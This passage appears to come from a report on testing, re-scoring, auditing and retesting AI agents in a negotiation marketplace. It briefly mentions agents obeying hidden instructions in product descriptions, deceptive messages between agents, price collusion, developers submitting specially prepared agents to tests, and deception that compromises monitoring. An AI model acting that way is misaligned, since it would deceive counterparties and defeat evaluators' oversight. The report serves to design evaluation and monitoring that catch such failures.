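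The testbed opened with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None involves agents that act or interact with other agents. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but has not set dates for the later phases. NIST's *FAQs* say that submitted data and models are protected as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. They also say that scores may not carry over to other data or tasks.

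A marketplace could copy the separation between those who write the tests, those who run them and those who take them. If the operator's staff write the scenarios and an outside body runs them, a developer would need a leak from one of the two to prepare. For agents that run on a developer's own servers, this protection lasts only until the first test, because the developer can then see the scenarios.

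Withholding scenarios makes it harder for outsiders to check that they are fair. The evaluator can publish a fingerprint of each scenario beforehand, then release a random third of them after the test and replace those with new ones. Suppose 6 of 30 scenarios contain an unfair trap, such as an order that no agent could complete within its limit. Releasing 10 at random would expose at least one of the six about 93% of the time. A developer whose agent fails an unreleased scenario should be able to ask a second evaluator to review it.

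### Re-scoring the stored runs

Suppose the marketplace admits a population of agents if overspending occurs in no more than 2% of runs. The evaluator reports overspending in 5 of 440 runs, or 1.1%, but has wrongly scored another 22 runs as clean. The correct count is 27 runs, or 6.1%, so the population should have failed.

A second evaluator re-scores 44 runs chosen at random. Each wrongly scored run has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and the probability that the sample includes at least one of the 22 is

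1 − C(418, 44) / C(440, 44) ≈ 0.91.

If the second evaluator finds no errors, it can rule out 28 or more wrongly scored runs with 95% confidence. There could still be up to 27, enough to hide the failure in this example. If only four runs were wrongly scored, the sample would miss all of them about two times in three.

The second evaluator should choose the sample only after the original evaluator has published a fingerprint of all its scores. Otherwise the original evaluator could correct only the scores for the sampled runs. To prove that nobody picked convenient runs, the parties can agree to derive the sample from an event they do not control, such as a future lottery draw.

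The second evaluator can check every run for harms that a program can detect, since comparing every order in 440 runs with the spending limit takes very little computation. Only scores that take a person's time need sampling. If an AI grader produced the original score, the second evaluator should first run the same grader again to see how often its scores change, to avoid mistaking this variation for bias.

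### A record that others can rebuild

Re-scoring is easier if every evaluator stores evidence the same way. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an open format that links each piece of evidence to a claim about what an agent did, and each claim to a recommendation of PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. Anyone with the evidence and the same version of the software can rebuild the record and compare its fingerprint with the original's. In the paper's example, someone changes a recommendation from BLOCK to PASS, and the software detects the change in three ways.

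The format separates evidence of what an agent did from evidence of the context. A hidden instruction in a product description shows that someone attempted an attack, but proving that the agent obeyed takes direct evidence, such as a record of the agent's own order. An AI grader's opinion never counts as proof, even if several graders agree. It can lead to a REVIEW, which requires a human decision, but not to an automatic BLOCK. Most findings of price-fixing in messages would be REVIEWs.

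A joint test would need to distinguish proof of what an agent did from context, separately for each agent. If a supplier's agent writes "your manager has approved $15,000", the message is proof of what the supplier's agent did, but only context for the buyer's agent. The record would have to show which agent each claim is about.

Rebuilding a record does not show that the evidence came from a real run, so a consistent set of invented orders would pass. Bousetouane plans to add signatures, which would identify who produced a record. For now, a marketplace would have to combine the format with signed logs. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company that created the format, and lists independent implementations as a future step.

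### Agents with planted faults

Re-scoring finds errors in stored scores, but two evaluators that use the same weak rule will make the same mistake. To test the rule, someone can enter an agent with a known fault and see whether the evaluator detects it. For example, an accreditation body could build a buyer's agent that splits a $15,000 order into two $7,500 orders to get around a $10,000 limit. A rule that compares each order separately with the limit would miss the violation.

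Bousetouane uses the same idea to check software. An automatic test introduces 31 defects into a valid record, such as a recommendation lowered from BLOCK to REVIEW, and passes only if the software catches every one. Because the software's makers chose the defects, the test does not show how the software handles tampering they did not think of.

Planted faults also help to correct the results. If the evaluator detects 18 of 20 planted cases of overspending, its detection rate is about 90%, so if it detects 27 failures among the real agents, there were probably about 30. But with only 20 planted cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 68%, which would mean about 40 real failures. The estimate also assumes that the planted faults are as easy to detect as the real ones. Careful agents entered in the same way would show how often the evaluator reports failures that did not happen.

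The evaluator's staff must not know which agents are planted, or they might look more closely at those. The accreditation body should publish a fingerprint of the list of planted agents before the test and reveal the list afterwards. Otherwise, an evaluator under pressure could dismiss a real agent's failure by claiming that the fault had been planted. Runs with planted agents do not count towards anyone's published result.

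### Why a repeated run may end differently

Outsiders can check a result by re-scoring the original record or by repeating the run. Re-scoring applies the rules again to the same record. If the rules are fixed, the score should be identical, so any difference means one of the evaluators made an error. Repeating the run creates a new record. If an agent overspends in 10% of otherwise identical runs, about nine in ten repeats will show no overspending, so a repeat without it doesn't show that the original record was false.

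A second evaluator should therefore repeat a series of runs and compare the rates. Suppose the payment service collapsed in 2 of the original 20 runs and in 5 of 20 new ones. If the true rate were the same in both series, a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time. The two results are compatible, though a real change could also go undetected in so few runs.

Saving the random numbers lets the evaluator reproduce when the spending limit falls and the order in which offers arrive. But the evaluator usually cannot make a model on a developer's server produce the same text again, and one different reply can change the rest of the negotiation.

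The EIO-Agents format keeps two records. One shows whether a behaviour occurred, and entries stay there even if the behaviour doesn't recur. The other shows how often the behaviour recurred in repeated tests. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs will not appear in any of three repeats 73% of the time, so a standard that counted only reproducible failures would discard most of the rare ones.

Repeating an evaluation has another advantage over re-scoring it, because the second evaluator builds its own test environment and may find a mistake in the original one. But the second evaluator may still repeat a mistake in the plan, or a developer may give it the same specially prepared agent.

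### How much access an auditor needs

Most of these checks are stronger if someone can look inside the developer's company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and the dates they give for the two highest levels depend on large investments.

| Level | Access | Estimated cost | When it could be feasible | What it could miss |
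|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions and some internal information, for weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
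| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and continuous monitoring, for years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification with hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, so outsiders would have to trust the developer that the tested agent is the released one. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors check this. AAL-2 audits of six developers would cost $6 million or more, compared with about $10,000 for the marketplace's runs. But these audits cover a whole company, including its security and decision-making. A marketplace could pay only for the check that the tested and released agents match, and perhaps share the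 result with other marketplaces.

An evaluator's access to developers does little to show that the evaluator behaved properly. To ensure proper conduct, Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on independence rules at AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-3, an oversight body can inspect the audit, and at AAL-4, several teams verify the findings independently.

Developers in a joint test may accept different levels of audit. If five accept an AAL-2 audit and the sixth accepts only AAL-1, the report should give the level for each agent instead of an average. A failure that depends on the sixth agent might not appear in the test if its developer submitted a more cautious version of it.

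### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Even an evaluator that no developer appoints or pays may depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant access to internal information through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, and that companies can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get less access the next year.

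A joint test gives each developer some extra power, because withdrawing its agent can ruin every composition that includes it. The entry agreement should therefore guarantee access for the whole series and let the evaluator publish without the developer's approval. Developers could correct factual errors before publication, and the report should list the corrections they requested. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. If a developer refuses access for a version check, the report could state that the match is unconfirmed, and the marketplace could restrict the agent until the developer cooperates.

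Using a government evaluator does not guarantee that outsiders can see the access terms. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that Edwards describes. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the department removed the details from its website within a week and did not immediately respond to questions about the removal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Evaluators may have good reasons to keep test material and security flaws confidential, but without the access terms a reader cannot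 tell whether the evaluator was free to report a failure.

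## When a result expires

Reid and colleagues use a hypothetical booking agent to show how a test goes out of date. The agent passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete there for scarce slots, everyone expects faster replies, and the other agents have adapted their strategies. Even if the booking agent has not changed, it was tested under conditions that no longer hold.

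The same could happen in the server marketplace if developers update the other agents or a new kind of agent enters. A result can even become wrong when every agent stays the same and only their shares of the negotiations change. Suppose a buyer's agent overspends in 1% of negotiations with B's suppliers and in 6% with C's. If 90% of its negotiations are with B's suppliers and the rest are with C's, it overspends in 1.5% overall, which is within a 2% limit. If B's share falls to 60%, the overall rate rises to 3%.

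### How a certificate can change the market

Deploying an agent can also change the conditions the evaluator tested it under. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the model's estimate is wrong once the bank acts on it.

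An ordinary test measures a model's average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead define the *performative risk* of a model with settings θ as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the size of the error on a case Z, E is the average over cases, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people act on the model. Changing the model therefore also changes the data it should be judged on.

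A published test result can have a similar effect. Suppose copies of a buyer's agent compete for the same stock, so the agent overspends in 1% of negotiations, plus another 0.5 percentage points for every 10% of the market it holds. The operator publishes the overspending rate, and buyers respond to it. If the published rate is 1.5%, the agent gets 35% of the market, and each additional 0.1 percentage points lowers its share by one percentage point.

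| Test | Market share at the time | Measured overspending |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1.5% |
| Second | 35% | 2.8% |
| Third | 22.5% | 2.1% |
| Fourth | 28.8% | 2.4% |

The agent would pass a 2% limit in the first test and fail it in the other three, although its developer changed nothing. The rate eventually settles at about 2.3%. If buyers reacted more than twice as strongly to the published figures, the swings would grow instead.

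Perdomo and colleagues found a similar condition for repeatedly retraining a model on new data. Retraining settles if the error measure has certain mathematical properties and small changes to the model have only a limited effect on the data. Otherwise it may never settle. A settled model is the best one for the conditions it creates, but those conditions may still be bad, just as the buyer's agent settles above the limit.

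Their framework assumes that deploying the same model at two times produces the same data. That rarely holds in a marketplace, where other developers keep changing their agents. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that people, institutions and algorithms also adapt to an agent's behavior, and that more capable agents may cause larger shifts. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the certified agent alone how long a result will stay valid.

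### How quickly agents change

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks which model leads an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about seven times during the term of a one-year certificate.

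These figures give only a rough idea of how fast a marketplace changes. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and deployers may keep using an older model. But updates to models that never lead the index also affect a marketplace. Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between 5 February and 28 May 2026. If each of the six kinds of agent in the server marketplace changed every 12 weeks, the marketplace would have an update every two weeks on average.

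Agents can also change without a recorded update. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 scored recordings from March to August 2026 of an agent conducting job interviews. The company's records showed three updates that affected the agent's behaviour, but its reliability also changed between updates. Possible reasons include a vendor changing the model without changing its name, changes to settings kept outside the code repository, and a different mix of job applicants.

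Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, this unexplained movement makes an old evaluation uncertain by as much as the largest change they observed around an update. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden changes, and it concerns one agent talking to people. It is still a good reason to set a retest date even if no developer reports an update.

### What should trigger a retest

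| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or harness version | A registered agent's fingerprint changes | Repeat selected compositions that include the agent |
| New tools or permissions | A buyer's agent gains access to payment details | Test the new permission before allowing it in the marketplace |
| New kind of agent | A seventh developer applies to enter | Test its agent alone, with each existing kind and in a mixture of all seven |
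| Large change in shares | One kind grows from 10% to 20% of negotiations | Recalculate the old results with the new shares |
| Serious incident | Agents overload the payment service | Restrict the agents involved and try to reproduce the failure |
| Fixed date | Ten weeks since the last full test | Repeat selected compositions even if nobody has reported a change |

The operator can use existing results to decide what counts as a large change in shares. In the earlier example of mixing A and B agents, the equation predicts that overspending will reach 5% when B's share is about 20%. An operator with a 5% limit could therefore require new runs once B's share passes 15%.

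New entrants need testing because their effect is hard to predict. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) gave AI systems access to more specialist agents and found no consistent effect on performance. Those specialists were there to help with a task, whereas independent suppliers also have their own interests and could be even less predictable.

For the fixed date, Zhang and Esposito give a formula that balances the cost of testing against the cost of relying on old information:

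weeks between tests = √(2c / k)

Here c is the cost of one test, and k is how much the expected weekly loss grows with each week since the last test. If k is $200 and a test costs $10,400, the best interval between tests is about ten weeks. If staff and legal work raise the cost to $100,000, the best interval is about 32 weeks. The formula assumes gradual drift and precise tests, so it cannot replace the other triggers, which respond to sudden changes.

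When a retest gives a worse result, the operator needs to know whether the agent or the market has changed. Reid and colleagues recommend both comparing an agent with a fixed internal baseline and updating the test environment. The evaluator can do both by running the agent with the original reference agents and with the current market's agents. If it does worse only with the current agents, the market is the more likely cause.

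The evaluator must also score runs the same way each time. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the agent's improvement seemed to level off when the stricter one joined. If a retest uses a new human or AI grader, that grader should also score some of the old runs.

### A cheap retest after one update

Suppose developer C releases a new version of its agent. Seven of the 22 compositions in the $4,400 plan for the server marketplace include C's agent: C alone, C with each of the other five kinds, and the mixture of all six. The evaluator wants to find out cheaply whether the new version makes the payment service collapse more often. The operator allows a collapse in at most 10% of runs.

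The evaluator repeats four of the seven compositions, for a total of 80 runs and $800. It picks the three with the highest collapse rates in the last full test and chooses the fourth at random from the rest. In that test, the service collapsed in 4 (5%) of the 80 runs with these four compositions. Before starting, the evaluator decides to repeat the full test if at least seven of the new runs end in a collapse.

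| True collapse rate with the new version | Chance that the cheap retest leads to a full test |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 11% |
| 10% (twice as high) | 70% |
| 15% (three times as high) | 97% |

If the update has no effect, the average cost is about $1,260, including the occasional unnecessary full test. If nine runs end in a collapse, the evaluator runs all 22 compositions. If only five do, the old result stays valid for now, but the test still has a 30% chance of missing a doubling of the collapse rate. The table's figures also depend on the old rate being 5%, which 80 runs measure only roughly.

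A new fault that appears with only one partner is easier to miss. If that partner is in one of the four compositions with low collapse rates, the random draw will leave that composition out three times in four. The evaluator should also compare every new version with the last full test, because small increases could each look harmless when compared only with the previous version.

Simulations give some support for concentrating on results that could change the decision. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) scored possible updates to an agent with a test that needed few resources, then chose which updates to examine with a limited number of resource-intensive tests. In a driving simulation, spreading the resource-intensive tests evenly led to an average loss of 0.0435 from picking the wrong update. Choosing the tests most likely to change the decision reduced that loss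 to 0.0055. The advantage was small in one poker game, and the main comparison in Melting Pot was inconclusive.

Their results also suggest that evaluators should not retest too soon. In another poker game, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements in the low-compute test made the agent worse when the other players had one step to adapt, and 51.7% did when they had eight. A short retest on the day of C's update could miss problems that arise only after other agents have adjusted, so the evaluator should either use long runs or repeat the retest a few weeks later.

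### What monitoring can add

The marketplace produces evidence between tests, and the operator can best collect it because each deployer sees only its own part of the market. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the marketplace's rules require participants to share monitoring data.

Monitoring can show that competing suppliers repeatedly raise their prices together. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate, so a search for suspicious messages would have found nothing. Prices can also rise together because a shared cost has gone up, such as the price of memory chips. The operator should first compare prices with costs and, if costs do not explain the rise, repeat the collusion test with the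 agents involved.

The operator can map which agents react to which others. If one supplier's agent announces a false shortage, the map might show that three others repeated the claim and that 20 buyers then paid more. It can also show that many agents have come to depend on one source. The order of events doesn't prove that the first message caused the later purchases, so the evaluator would still need a replacement experiment.

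*Shared incident reports.* Suppose three buyers each receive one duplicate order from the same supplier. Each buyer might treat it as an isolated error, but someone who saw all three reports might suspect a problem in how two kinds of agent interact. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mainly contain failures that have already become public, while companies don't disclose the smaller ones they find internally. A marketplace should therefore require reports of near misses, including orders that its controls blocked.

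Reports may rise only because people have become more willing to make them. Zhang and Esposito dealt with a similar problem by comparing support tickets about interviews with tickets about technical issues. The marketplace could likewise compare complaints about overspending with complaints about late deliveries. This would correct for a general increase in complaints, but not for publicity that encourages people to report overspending specifically.

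Incident reports can also contain prices, customer data and confidential instructions. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to examine what organisations should log and share after AI incidents. Until it publishes guidance, a marketplace could let participants share the type and time of a failure and the agent versions involved, and give only the evaluator access to the full records.

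### Why nobody can watch an open environment

On the open internet, no single platform connects all the agents. A buyer's agent might find a supplier through one service, negotiate by email and pay through another, so nobody sees the whole transaction. Reid and colleagues point out that there is no natural place to monitor these interactions and no organisation responsible for doing so.

Deployers could pool their logs voluntarily, but if the participants ran 30% of all agents and agents met at random, the pool would contain both sides of only 9% of two-agent interactions. Even the pooled records may be hard to combine unless agents have identities that other parties can check.

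Reid and colleagues say that methods for combining partial data from several organisations are at an early stage. For now, a joint result from an open environment should expire early, because nobody can reliably tell when the mix of agents has changed.

### Whether certification becomes too expensive

With an update every two weeks, repeating all 440 runs each time would cost about $114,000 a year, not counting staff. Starting with the cheap retest would cut this to about $33,000 if none of the updates made a difference. Retesting could also delay useful updates, and a developer might leave a known fault unfixed to avoid losing a certificate. The operator could allow urgent fixes immediately but lower the agent's spending limit until the retest is done.

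Narrower claims can last longer because fewer changes affect them.

| Claim | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|
| The marketplace blocks every order above the buyer's limit | A change to the marketplace's software or a way around the block |
| This version of A tried to overspend in fewer than 2% of negotiations with these five versions | A change to any of the six versions or to the test conditions |
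| A tries to overspend in fewer than 2% of negotiations in this marketplace | Any of those changes, a new kind of agent or a shift in shares |
| Suppliers' agents in this marketplace do not collude | Any change in how the suppliers' agents react to each other |

The first claim lasts longest because it does not depend on how agents behave. Operators and deployers can make more such claims possible by restricting what agents can do. An agent that can only order listed products at a fixed price needs fewer joint tests than one that can negotiate contracts, but it is also less useful.

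A narrower claim does not help a buyer who needs the broader one. The block on excessive orders could work perfectly for years while suppliers' agents learned to keep prices just below the buyers' limits. To find out whether prices are still competitive, the operator would have to keep monitoring the market and pay for new tests when the agents change.
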